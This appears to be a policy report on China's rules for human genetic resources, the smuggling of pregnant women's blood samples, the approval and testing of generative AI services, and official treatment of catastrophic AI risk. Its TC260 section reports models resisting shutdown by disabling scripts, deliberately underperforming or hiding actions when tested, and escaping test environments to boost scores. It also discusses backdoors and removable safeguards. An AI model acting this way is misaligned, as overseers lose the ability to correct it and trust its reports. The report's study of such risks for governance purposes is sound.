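- Joint research with a foreign partner needs the ministry's approval. A clinical trial that aims to get a drug or device approved for sale in China needs only a filing, provided that no samples leave the country and approved institutions handle them.
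- Anyone who ships, posts or carries samples out of China needs an export certificate from the ministry.
- A Chinese institution that gives genetic data to a foreign one must first tell the ministry who will receive it, for what purpose and at what risk, and must hand over a backup copy.

Suppose a Swiss drug company wants to study blood from 2,000 Chinese patients in its own laboratory in Basel. Under the draft, it would go through these steps:

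1. The company finds a Chinese hospital, university or firm as a partner.
2. Ethics committees in both countries review the project, or the company accepts the Chinese committee's opinion.
3. The partners apply jointly, enclosing the research plan, the patients' consent form and an agreement on how to share the benefits. They can include the export plan in the same application.
4. The ministry decides within 20 working days, which it can extend by ten. Time spent on expert assessment doesn't count.
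5. Customs clears the samples once it sees the export certificate.
6. The Chinese partner takes a real part in the research throughout and receives a copy of all records and data.
7. Within six months of the permit's expiry, both partners report on what they did with the samples.

The controls on sending genetic data abroad are looser than those on sending samples, although data are easier to copy. *Statistic tells* (Song, Liu and Meng, 2025) points out that an institution that sends data abroad has to file a copy at home but doesn't need a permit.

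### From the 1998 measures to the 2026 revision

The 1998 interim measures claimed human genetic resources for the state and required approval for collecting them, sending them abroad and using them in international projects. The 2019 regulation replaced the measures and covered data as well as physical samples. The Biosecurity Law then gave the system a basis in statute. It also doubled the fines for foreign parties with large illegal gains, as Zhou and Wang explain in *Biosafety Law*.

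Since 2023 most changes have loosened the rules. The science ministry's 2023 rules under the State Council regulation excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. They also raised the approval threshold for population studies from 500 people to 3,000 and exempted trials for market authorisation from collection permits, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In April 2025 the health ministry, by then in charge of the rules, confirmed that swabs, urine, serum, plasma and similar samples need no permit if they contain only traces of genetic material (Covington's *China’s NHC Issues Updated Guidelines on Human Genetic Resources Management* (2025)).

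The ministry published its draft revision on 8 May 2026. The table compares the draft with the 2023 rules and is based mainly on *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Subject | 2023 rules | May 2026 draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population studies that need approval to collect samples | Over 3,000 people | Over 10,000 people, with a ban on splitting projects to stay below the limit | Mostly eased |
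| Test for a foreign institution | Foreign ownership of 50 percent or more, or significant foreign influence | Foreign ownership of 50 percent or more | Eased |
| Filing for trials in which no data leave China | Ordinary filing | Confirmation on the same working day | Eased |
| Data in papers and conference talks | Advance report and backup, which could take one to two weeks | Deposit in a state database counts as the report | Eased for researchers |
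| Data shared within an approved joint project | No separate report if the agreement provides for joint use | The application must also name the foreign recipient | Tightened |

The final version came out on 11 November 2026 and took effect the same day. It has 61 articles, one more than the draft, so some details may have changed. The ministry confirms in its summary that the new rules under the State Council regulation simplify procedures for sharing data and speed up approval in urgent cases. Xinhua confirms that foreign collection is still barred and that joint research and sample exports still need approval.

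State media mainly presented the revision as tighter regulation. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) put national security first and mentioned the smoother procedures further down. Lawyers for foreign companies saw the draft as a loosening. Morgan Lewis' *Strategic Compliance* (2026) called it "major regulatory relief" for deals in which the transfer of samples and trial data had been the most regulated bottleneck. The lawyers' reading fits the draft better. The new ownership test may also open a gap, because a company with a Chinese majority could escape the bar on foreign entities even if its foreign investor can veto its decisions. Gu and colleagues caution that regulators might still consider such vetoes.

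### Permits and penalties

The ministries issued 5,690 permits in 2021 and 6,900 in 2022, according to Song and colleagues' study of the official records. The number fell to about 5,400 in 2023 and 2,214 in 2024. Much of the fall came from narrower rules, under which many projects no longer needed a permit. International research still accounted for 1,871 of the permits in 2024. Permits to export samples were much rarer, with none in 2021, one in 2022 and ten in each of the next two years. However, a single permit can cover many samples.

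The science ministry punished only eight violations between 2015 and 2020. It revoked two permits held by AstraZeneca, the British drug company, for transferring leftover samples from an approved project without permission. It also punished affiliates of BGI, a Chinese national champion. The last two penalties, in December 2020, were for false application documents.

Song and colleagues found no administrative penalties from 2021 to 2024, when the Biosecurity Law allowed larger fines. They suggest that applicants had begun to check their own applications and withdraw doubtful ones. Revocations, which include voluntary withdrawals, rose from 203 in 2023 to 236 in 2024. Self-checking may be part of the explanation, but an increase of 33 is weak evidence of better compliance. Officials may also have inspected less, or punished violators privately, as Shanghai's health authority did after the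 gene-editing death.

### The smuggled blood samples

The criminal cases are much larger. In 2025, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a group that had smuggled blood from more than 100,000 pregnant women out of China and earned over 30 million yuan. The group operated in 23 provinces and advertised fetal sex tests and genetic disease screening on social media, according to *超10万份孕妇血样被偷运出境* (2026), a report in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

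A second case began in March 2025, when customs officers in Shenzhen searched a van and found 527 tubes of blood inside a loudspeaker. Each tube came with a request for a fetal sex test at a laboratory outside mainland China. *央视曝光：3.8万份孕妇血样，被偷运出境* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's finance channel (央视财经), describes the investigation. Officers compared packaging and addresses with those from earlier seizures, followed a second car and watched the parcel lockers the group used to pass on samples. In January 2026, more than 220 officers made coordinated raids in several provinces and arrested 37 people. They intercepted about 2,000 tubes and found that about 38,000 had already left the mainland. The case has gone to prosecutors.

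Both groups were selling illegal tests for fetal sex. Chinese hospitals may not reveal a fetus's sex without a medical reason, because some parents would abort girls. In the Shenzhen case, women paid 1,500 to 3,500 yuan for a test that cost about 300 yuan at the laboratory, and couriers received 20 to 30 yuan per tube. That left middlemen at least 1,170 yuan per sample, which explains why a strict permit system did not stop the trade.

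Chinese officials also describe the trade as a threat to national security. On 4 October 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign organisations were using medical testing as a pretext to collect blood and obtain Chinese genetic resources. The press reported the Guangzhou case alongside this warning, but the published facts suggest that the parents wanted to know their baby's sex and the smugglers wanted money. They do not show that a foreign laboratory kept the women's genomes or that a foreign government wanted them. Even 保密观's *3.8万余份孕妇血样被偷运出境，国家生物安全遭威胁* (2026), a commentary from an outlet about protecting secrets, describes foreign misuse of the data only as a risk, and lists it after the effects on the sex ratio and the danger of infection from unhygienic blood collection.

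The enforcement record is mixed. Investigators dismantled large networks, but in the Shenzhen case they intercepted only about 5 percent of the samples they know about. Song and colleagues found just one earlier conviction for smuggling genetic material between 2021 and 2024. That case also involved sending pregnant women's blood to Hong Kong for sex tests, and the defendant had run the business for about three years.

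### The charge that China keeps its own data and collects everyone else's

In *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, a 2026 Jamestown Foundation article, Nye and Sun argue that these rules are part of a one-way system in which China keeps its own population's genetic data at home while its companies and scientists gather data from abroad.

For the first half, they cite the ban on foreign collection, the duty to give Chinese partners all data from joint projects, and the new deposit rule for publications. The deposits go to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state database in Beijing whose main archive grew from over 15 petabytes in mid-2022 to more than 100 in February 2026. They contrast this with GenBank, the American database that lets anyone, including Chinese scientists, download genetic sequences without restriction. Foreign scientists cannot obtain Chinese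 genetic resources on similar terms.

Most of the evidence for the second half concerns BGI. Nye and Sun cite a 2021 Reuters investigation, which found that BGI had developed a prenatal test with Chinese military hospitals and that data from more than 500 women tested abroad were in the China National GeneBank, which BGI operates. BGI had sold the test in at least 52 countries, and 8.4 million women had taken it worldwide. Nye and Sun conclude that Chinese institutions with state links can study foreign populations at scale, and that this may give China an advantage in biotechnology.

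BGI has denied giving data from the test to Chinese authorities for national security or defence purposes. Nye and Sun respond that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support intelligence work. The law is a reason not to rely on BGI's denial, but not evidence that officials have asked for the data. The Ministry of State Security's warning about foreign blood collection amounts to the same accusation against foreigners.

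The first half of the argument is stronger, though it overstates how closed China is. China has issued thousands of permits for international projects, and four American drug companies together took part in about 8 percent of the projects in 2023–24. Song and colleagues add that Chinese regulators approved the release of data for a map of Chinese genomes in *Nature*, although some Chinese scholars objected on security grounds. The deposit rule is also less of a change than Nye and Sun suggest, because researchers already had to give the state a backup copy before publishing. Gu and colleagues treat the same provision as a simplification.

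GenBank is also an imperfect comparison, because it holds sequences from all kinds of organisms, and Western databases that link patients' genomes to their medical records usually restrict access.

The second half depends on how much foreign data reaches China, which nobody outside BGI knows. The 500 women are about 6 in every 100,000 of those who took the test, and Nye and Sun themselves say that the amount is uncertain and that other countries' laws limit it. Since April 2025 the United States has also banned transfers to China of genomic data on 100 or more Americans. Nye and Sun reply that such bans apply only to a short list of countries, while China's permit system applies to all foreigners.

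If the charge is right, China is free-riding on other countries' openness with data, which is different from free-riding on their biosecurity. This could benefit China commercially and perhaps give it intelligence.

### Why the rules do little against pandemics

The permit system makes weak administrative capacity a less likely explanation for the missing rule on DNA screening. A government that can process 6,900 permits in a year and follow parcels of blood across several provinces could probably require a few hundred companies to check their orders. But screening orders is harder than checking permits, because a DNA provider has to judge both the sequence and the customer, while a customs officer who finds a tube of blood only has to ask for the certificate.

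These rules require a permit based on whether genetic material is human and Chinese, not on whether it could hurt anyone. The genome of an engineered virus is not a human genetic resource, so these rules would not stop a company from selling it abroad. They also don't cover most throat swabs, the usual sample for detecting a respiratory virus, although the separate rules on transporting pathogens may apply.

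The closest link to catastrophic risk is the fear that someone could use the data to find diseases to which a particular population is vulnerable. 愛傳媒's *3.8萬份孕婦血樣遭走私出境 深圳破獲跨境黑色產業鏈* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese outlet, mentions research on disease susceptibility as one possible use of the smuggled blood, but gives no evidence that anyone has done such research with these samples. Keeping blood samples in China also would not stop a pathogen that infects everyone.

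The permits could cause harm in an outbreak, because a foreign laboratory would need a Chinese partner and the ministry's approval to study patients' blood. The May draft under the State Council regulation would reduce this risk with an emergency procedure, in which the ministry approves applications within five working days of receiving complete documents. A foreign laboratory would still need a Chinese institution willing to apply with it.

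## How generative AI services are approved and policed

Unlike a DNA supplier, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public must assess the product's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The assessment grew out of controls on online media and mostly concerns what the chatbot writes.

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, covers the software that decides what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. A second rule, on synthetic media, has applied since January 2023 to AI-made text, speech, music, images and virtual people. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that both rules require providers to file if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Under the second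 rule, companies that supply the technology to such providers must also file.

After ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). These Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. They reuse the filing procedure from the first rule and the labelling duty from the second, as the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows.

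Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect intellectual property and personal rights. Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the generated content, so a company can't simply blame the user or the model. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities (article 14). Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms (article 19).

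The duty to file still depends on whether a service could influence opinion or mobilise people, not on how much computing power was used to train the model or whether it could help with dangerous work. A harmless chatbot with a million users would therefore have to file, while a specialist tool for a few hundred chemists might not.

### One chatbot's route to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to release it as a chatbot app. It would go through these steps:

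1. It tests the training data, the model and its safety measures, normally against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.
2. It applies through the local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing.
3. It launches the app, displaying the model's name and filing number.
4. It monitors what users type and what the model writes, and suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal material.
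5. It repeats the safety assessment after any important update to the model.

If the company had built its app on another firm's filed model, it would only have to register with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China describes both routes in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

In practice, "filing" a generative AI service works more like applying for a licence than notifying a regulator, though the Interim Measures do not specify how officials should judge an application. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that providers must pass before release. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). A simple notification would not require two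 months or the one-to-one guidance that Beijing offers.

The system has grown quickly. The table combines the CAC's latest totals with the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Period | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added from January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
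| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Foreign companies also go through the filing process. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that seven on-phone AI services completed filing in July 2026, including ones from Apple and Samsung. The CAC's notice counts only successful filings, not refusals or withdrawals, so outsiders can't tell how often the assessment stops a model or forces a company to change one.

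### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration. The organisations that drafted it include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

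| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of the data of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
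| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

The tester draws these questions from larger banks. The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions. Two others, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should not refuse, must hold at least 500 each. The provider must update all three banks monthly. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly.

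The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider can't pass by putting a strict filter on an otherwise unacceptable model. A model that refuses every political question would also fail, because the questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". It has to discuss these subjects in a way that the tester accepts.

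These tests are demanding on paper, but the provider builds the question banks and could choose questions that its model already handles well. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods, and writing their own questions would reduce this problem. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

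### What the 31 categories cover

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks in the standard's first appendix. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, which gives some idea of its drafters' priorities.

| Group | Categories | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
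| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | None |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | None |

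Three of the first group's eight categories are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The other five are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Two of the seven categories on personal rights concern privacy.

A tester could still fail a model that explained how to make a pathogen. The answer might count as endangering national security or other people's health, or as content that another law prohibits. The terrorism category fits less well because it covers promoting terrorism, which instructions alone don't do. However, the standard doesn't require any questions about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a provider could meet every minimum without discovering that its model helps people make them.

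The pass mark is also badly suited to rare, severe harm. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions did concern weapons, and the model gave dangerous help on all 20 but answered the rest acceptably. It would score 98 percent and pass. An average makes sense for insults or factual errors, where one bad answer does limited damage, but one useful answer about a pathogen, given to the wrong person, could do more harm than thousands of insults.

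The categories cannot capture loss of control, even indirectly, because they describe the content of an answer, whereas loss of control concerns what a system does, such as copying itself to another computer or resisting shutdown. The standard requires providers to check their models for hidden backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. These measures are useful, but they mainly protect the model from outsiders.

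Zhang and colleagues similarly find that Chinese AI regulation as a whole mainly targets harmful content and security problems. Non-binding Chinese frameworks do cover weapons and loss of control, but a provider can complete its filing without following them.

### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Hangzhou company therefore does not have to file with the CAC while it trains its model, and its own engineers could use the model for years without a filing.

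This is reasonable for most of the 31 categories, since an offensive answer that only a few engineers see does little harm. It makes much less sense for catastrophic risk, because even before launch, thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could cause trouble while writing and running code on the company's own computers.

The exemption has limits. Once a company decides to launch, it must show that its training data meet the standard, so a sensible developer will filter them from the start. Ordinary laws on data and crime apply throughout.

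Newer measures on AI ethics review, issued by the industry ministry and nine other institutions on 2 April 2026, also apply directly to research, according to aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution may pay an outside service centre to do the first review, but the same centre may not do the second.

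Ethics review could become the main Chinese check on dangerous AI research, because it applies long before launch. For now it is hard to rely on, partly because two state-linked institutes are still planning standards on how to assess the risks and what skills reviewers need. Ethics committees may also struggle to refuse a project their employer wants, a weakness that the fatal gene-editing trial in Shanghai exposed in medicine.

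### Labels, AI companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Three later measures extend the system beyond the 2023 rules. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers since September 2025. Visible labels warn viewers, and embedded ones can help platforms recognise the files. Labels make fraud and fake news somewhat harder if nobody removes them, but they don't stop a user from getting weapon instructions that he doesn't intend to publish.

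The rules on human-like AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, address a different kind of harm. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. Under the rules, as aisafetychina summarises them:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.
- Users under 14 need parental consent.
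- If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The December 2025 draft went further on suicide risk by requiring a person to take over the conversation. The CAC dropped this requirement after consultation, probably because large services would have struggled to comply. Merits & Tree adds that providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a product to control users psychologically or make them dependent.

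These rules are evidence that China regulates AI for reasons beyond censorship, since a teenager's attachment to a chatbot poses no obvious threat to the Communist Party. Safety researchers elsewhere also worry about manipulation by AI, but the Chinese rules deal with the manipulation of lonely or vulnerable users, not of a system's own developers.

The third measure is an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. Zhang and colleagues report that it added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The amendment gives AI regulation a firmer legal basis than the CAC's departmental rules. But the new language is general and sets no test that a dangerous model would fail, so its effect depends on what ministries write under it.

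A dedicated AI law could do more. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, although two articles in state media had argued in April that it was too early for a unified law.

### Takedowns and penalties

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers officials to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data, and the Measures contain no fines of their own. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, officials can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly and order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

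Much of the visible enforcement comes through campaigns. In April 2026, the CAC began a two-phase campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. The second focused on false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives totals for both phases.

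| Action | First phase, reported in July 2026 | Second phase, reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| AI goods taken off sale | Over 1,300 | Not reported |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | Not reported |

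Officials seem to look for services that skipped filing, judging by the 14,000 products, though that total also includes other offences and the CAC did not publish a breakdown. Huawei responded by adding a check for filing and labels to its app store. If other stores do the same, an unfiled app will have trouble reaching most phone users even if no inspector has noticed it.

The published cases give a better idea of what officials pursue. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes accounts that used AI to rewrite the plots of classic novels, fake disaster scenes, swap celebrities' faces into videos and make disturbing cartoons for children. Several platforms hosted AI characters with pornographic pictures or conversations. The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as possible penalties for those that refused to change, but did not say how large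 the fines would be.

Police also act against individual users. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several of which involved AI. One man used AI tools to fake a video of a car crash. Most of those involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

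None of these published cases concerns a model that helped someone work towards a weapon. The nearest example is in the CAC's account of the first phase, where it credited the developer MiniMax with blocking attempts to use its AI to write computer viruses and phishing software. So Chinese companies do police some dangerous uses, and the regulator approves. But the CAC gave no figures for such attempts and described no official test of MiniMax's systems.

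### Political answers as a test of the rules

If content rules strongly shape Chinese models, the effect should be clearest in their answers about politics, which the state cares about most. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Each model received a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by liberal-democratic standards, or sided with state authority.

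The Chinese models varied in how they handled political questions. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and tended to endorse official positions. Their behaviour is consistent with the national standard, which penalises a model for refusing too many questions about China, but the test can't prove that the standard caused it.

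Training data are another possible cause. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English. A model trained on text written under censorship will probably reproduce some of the official view without any instruction from a regulator. But the gap between languages was much larger in the Chinese models, which suggests their developers' choices matter too.

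Models generally gave less pro-China answers when told that a company in the United States was using them. Chinese models did the same when run inside software for coding agents, which carry out tasks step by step instead of just chatting. Some developers had retrained Qwen models to make them less pro-China, with partial success.

The content rules therefore seem to control models only partly, even on the subject that the tests cover most thoroughly. A model can give acceptable answers to a Chinese tester and different ones to an American programmer. If developers trained models to refuse requests about weapons in the same way, those refusals might also weaken when a model is used in another language or as an agent. This is only an analogy, because training on political opinions differs from training on dangerous requests, but it is a good reason to test refusals in several settings.

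### What regulators could add

Officials can put 1,245 services through a safety assessment and get app stores to check for the filing number, so they could also require a test for catastrophic risk. Lack of expertise is a more plausible obstacle than lack of administrative capacity, because writing and marking questions about pathogens takes biologists. The question bank would also be dangerous if it leaked.

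Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require evaluations of catastrophic risk, and that leading developers commit in advance to safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. They are optimistic partly because they think the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. This reads too much into the standard, because its marks measure how often a model's answers are acceptable, not what the model can do for a skilled person who keeps trying.

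TC260 could add weapons to the standard as a 32nd category, with its own much stricter pass mark, simply by revising the document. Requiring companies to test models before their own staff start using them would be harder. The CAC and its partner agencies would have to narrow the exemption in article 2, or the ministries behind the new ethics reviews would have to include such tests in those reviews.

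## Catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy documents

In Chinese policy, the most explicit warnings about catastrophic AI risk appear in the documents with the least legal force. TC260, the committee responsible for China's national standard for generative AI, has described AI-assisted weapons and loss of control as dangers in voluntary guidance since 2024, but the standard itself does not require any test questions about weapons. The starkest warning, published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is not legally binding.

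The table runs roughly from the most binding documents to the least.

| Document | Date | Force | Treatment of weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | October 2025 | Binding law | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risk |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Party and government plan, mainly for officials | Lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area to monitor |
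| GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Formally voluntary, but used for filing | No compulsory questions on either |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024–2026 | Guidance | Describes both dangers |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | Mainly other incidents, such as cyberattacks |
| AI safety commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | Companies' promises | Testing before release; since 2025, misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
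| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Proposal by a laboratory and a consultancy | Detailed thresholds for both |
| *Qiushi* essay | November 2026 | Party commentary | AI could threaten human survival |

### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It has issued a new version every September since. Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) described version 2.0 as a shift from a fixed list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life. The CAC guided the work on version 3.0 and its technical centre helped write it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so the text is probably close to the regulator's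 thinking.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI may lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Control may be lost over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | A separate section covers AI-driven cyberattacks, including ones that AI agents start themselves |
| Open-weight models | Less prominent than in 2.0 | Abuse is a growing concern | Users may remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
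| Loss of control | A possibility for the future | "Prevent loss of control" becomes a governing principle | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown and deceived testers |

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models (the usual Chinese term for open-weight models). On their reading, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, TC260 had recognised that models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training. Data that teaches a model enough biology to help a vaccine researcher also teaches it some of what a weapon-maker needs, so developers can't solve the problem just by deleting illegal content from their data.

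TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a problem that has already begun. A boxed passage lists behaviour that the industry has reported. Some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might exceed human foresight and control. The preface lists automated cyberattacks among the new dangers but does not mention biological weapons.

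The framework also serves economic aims. TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software as a safety risk. Still, TC260 commits to studying shared norms for catastrophic AI risk, which goes well beyond political content.

TC260 acknowledges that safeguards on open-weight models may be removed, weakened or bypassed. It weighs this against the weaknesses of closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can't easily audit. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These prohibitions are unlikely to stop someone who wants a weapon. A review before release would do more. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see Beijing moving towards such a review for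 the most capable models.

Testing lags behind the guidance even for more ordinary risks. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

### Emergency planning for AI

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a National Emergency Response Plan. It lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, defined in their paper as events likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They may be right,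 but the list is weak evidence. It also includes data security incidents, most of which injure nobody, and *anquan*, the word translated as "security", is broad enough for the AI entry to mean data leaks or online rumours.

Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, are better evidence. In April 2025 he called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework uses almost the same words under its principle of preventing loss of control, and so applies Xi's general instruction to a specific danger.

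Zhang and colleagues explain that China's emergency law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases: preparation, monitoring, containment and rebuilding. TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that it drafted in December 2024 and finalised in September 2025. Under the guidelines, a provider that discovers someone has tampered with its model should already have an emergency plan and be monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. It should then assign the incident to one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, contain the damage and later review how well it responded.

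This is sensible preparation for a cyberattack or a planted backdoor. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models. They do little to help a provider judge whether its next model could assist in making a pathogen, or decide what to do if it could.

### Official warnings and the missing AI law

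AI's role in biological weapons was slow to enter official documents outside TC260's framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a government white paper on arms control in late 2025 covered AI and dual-use chemicals but not other AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks. Around the same time, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Official language then changed quickly, and in September 2026 the CAC flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). This matters because the CAC controls the filing system and could require tests for both risks.

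The *Qiushi* essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials look to *Qiushi* for the Party's line, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise the subject, but it does not require companies to do any testing.

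Beijing can worry about losing control of AI without wanting to slow its development. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks. But when American AI leaders called for slower development that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). On a visit to Washington soon afterwards, Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

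A dedicated AI law could turn such statements into duties, but China has been promising one for years. The State Council included AI legislation in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 official plans suggested no rush to pass a law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. According to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and said China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The legislature would still have to pass any law the agency pushes for.

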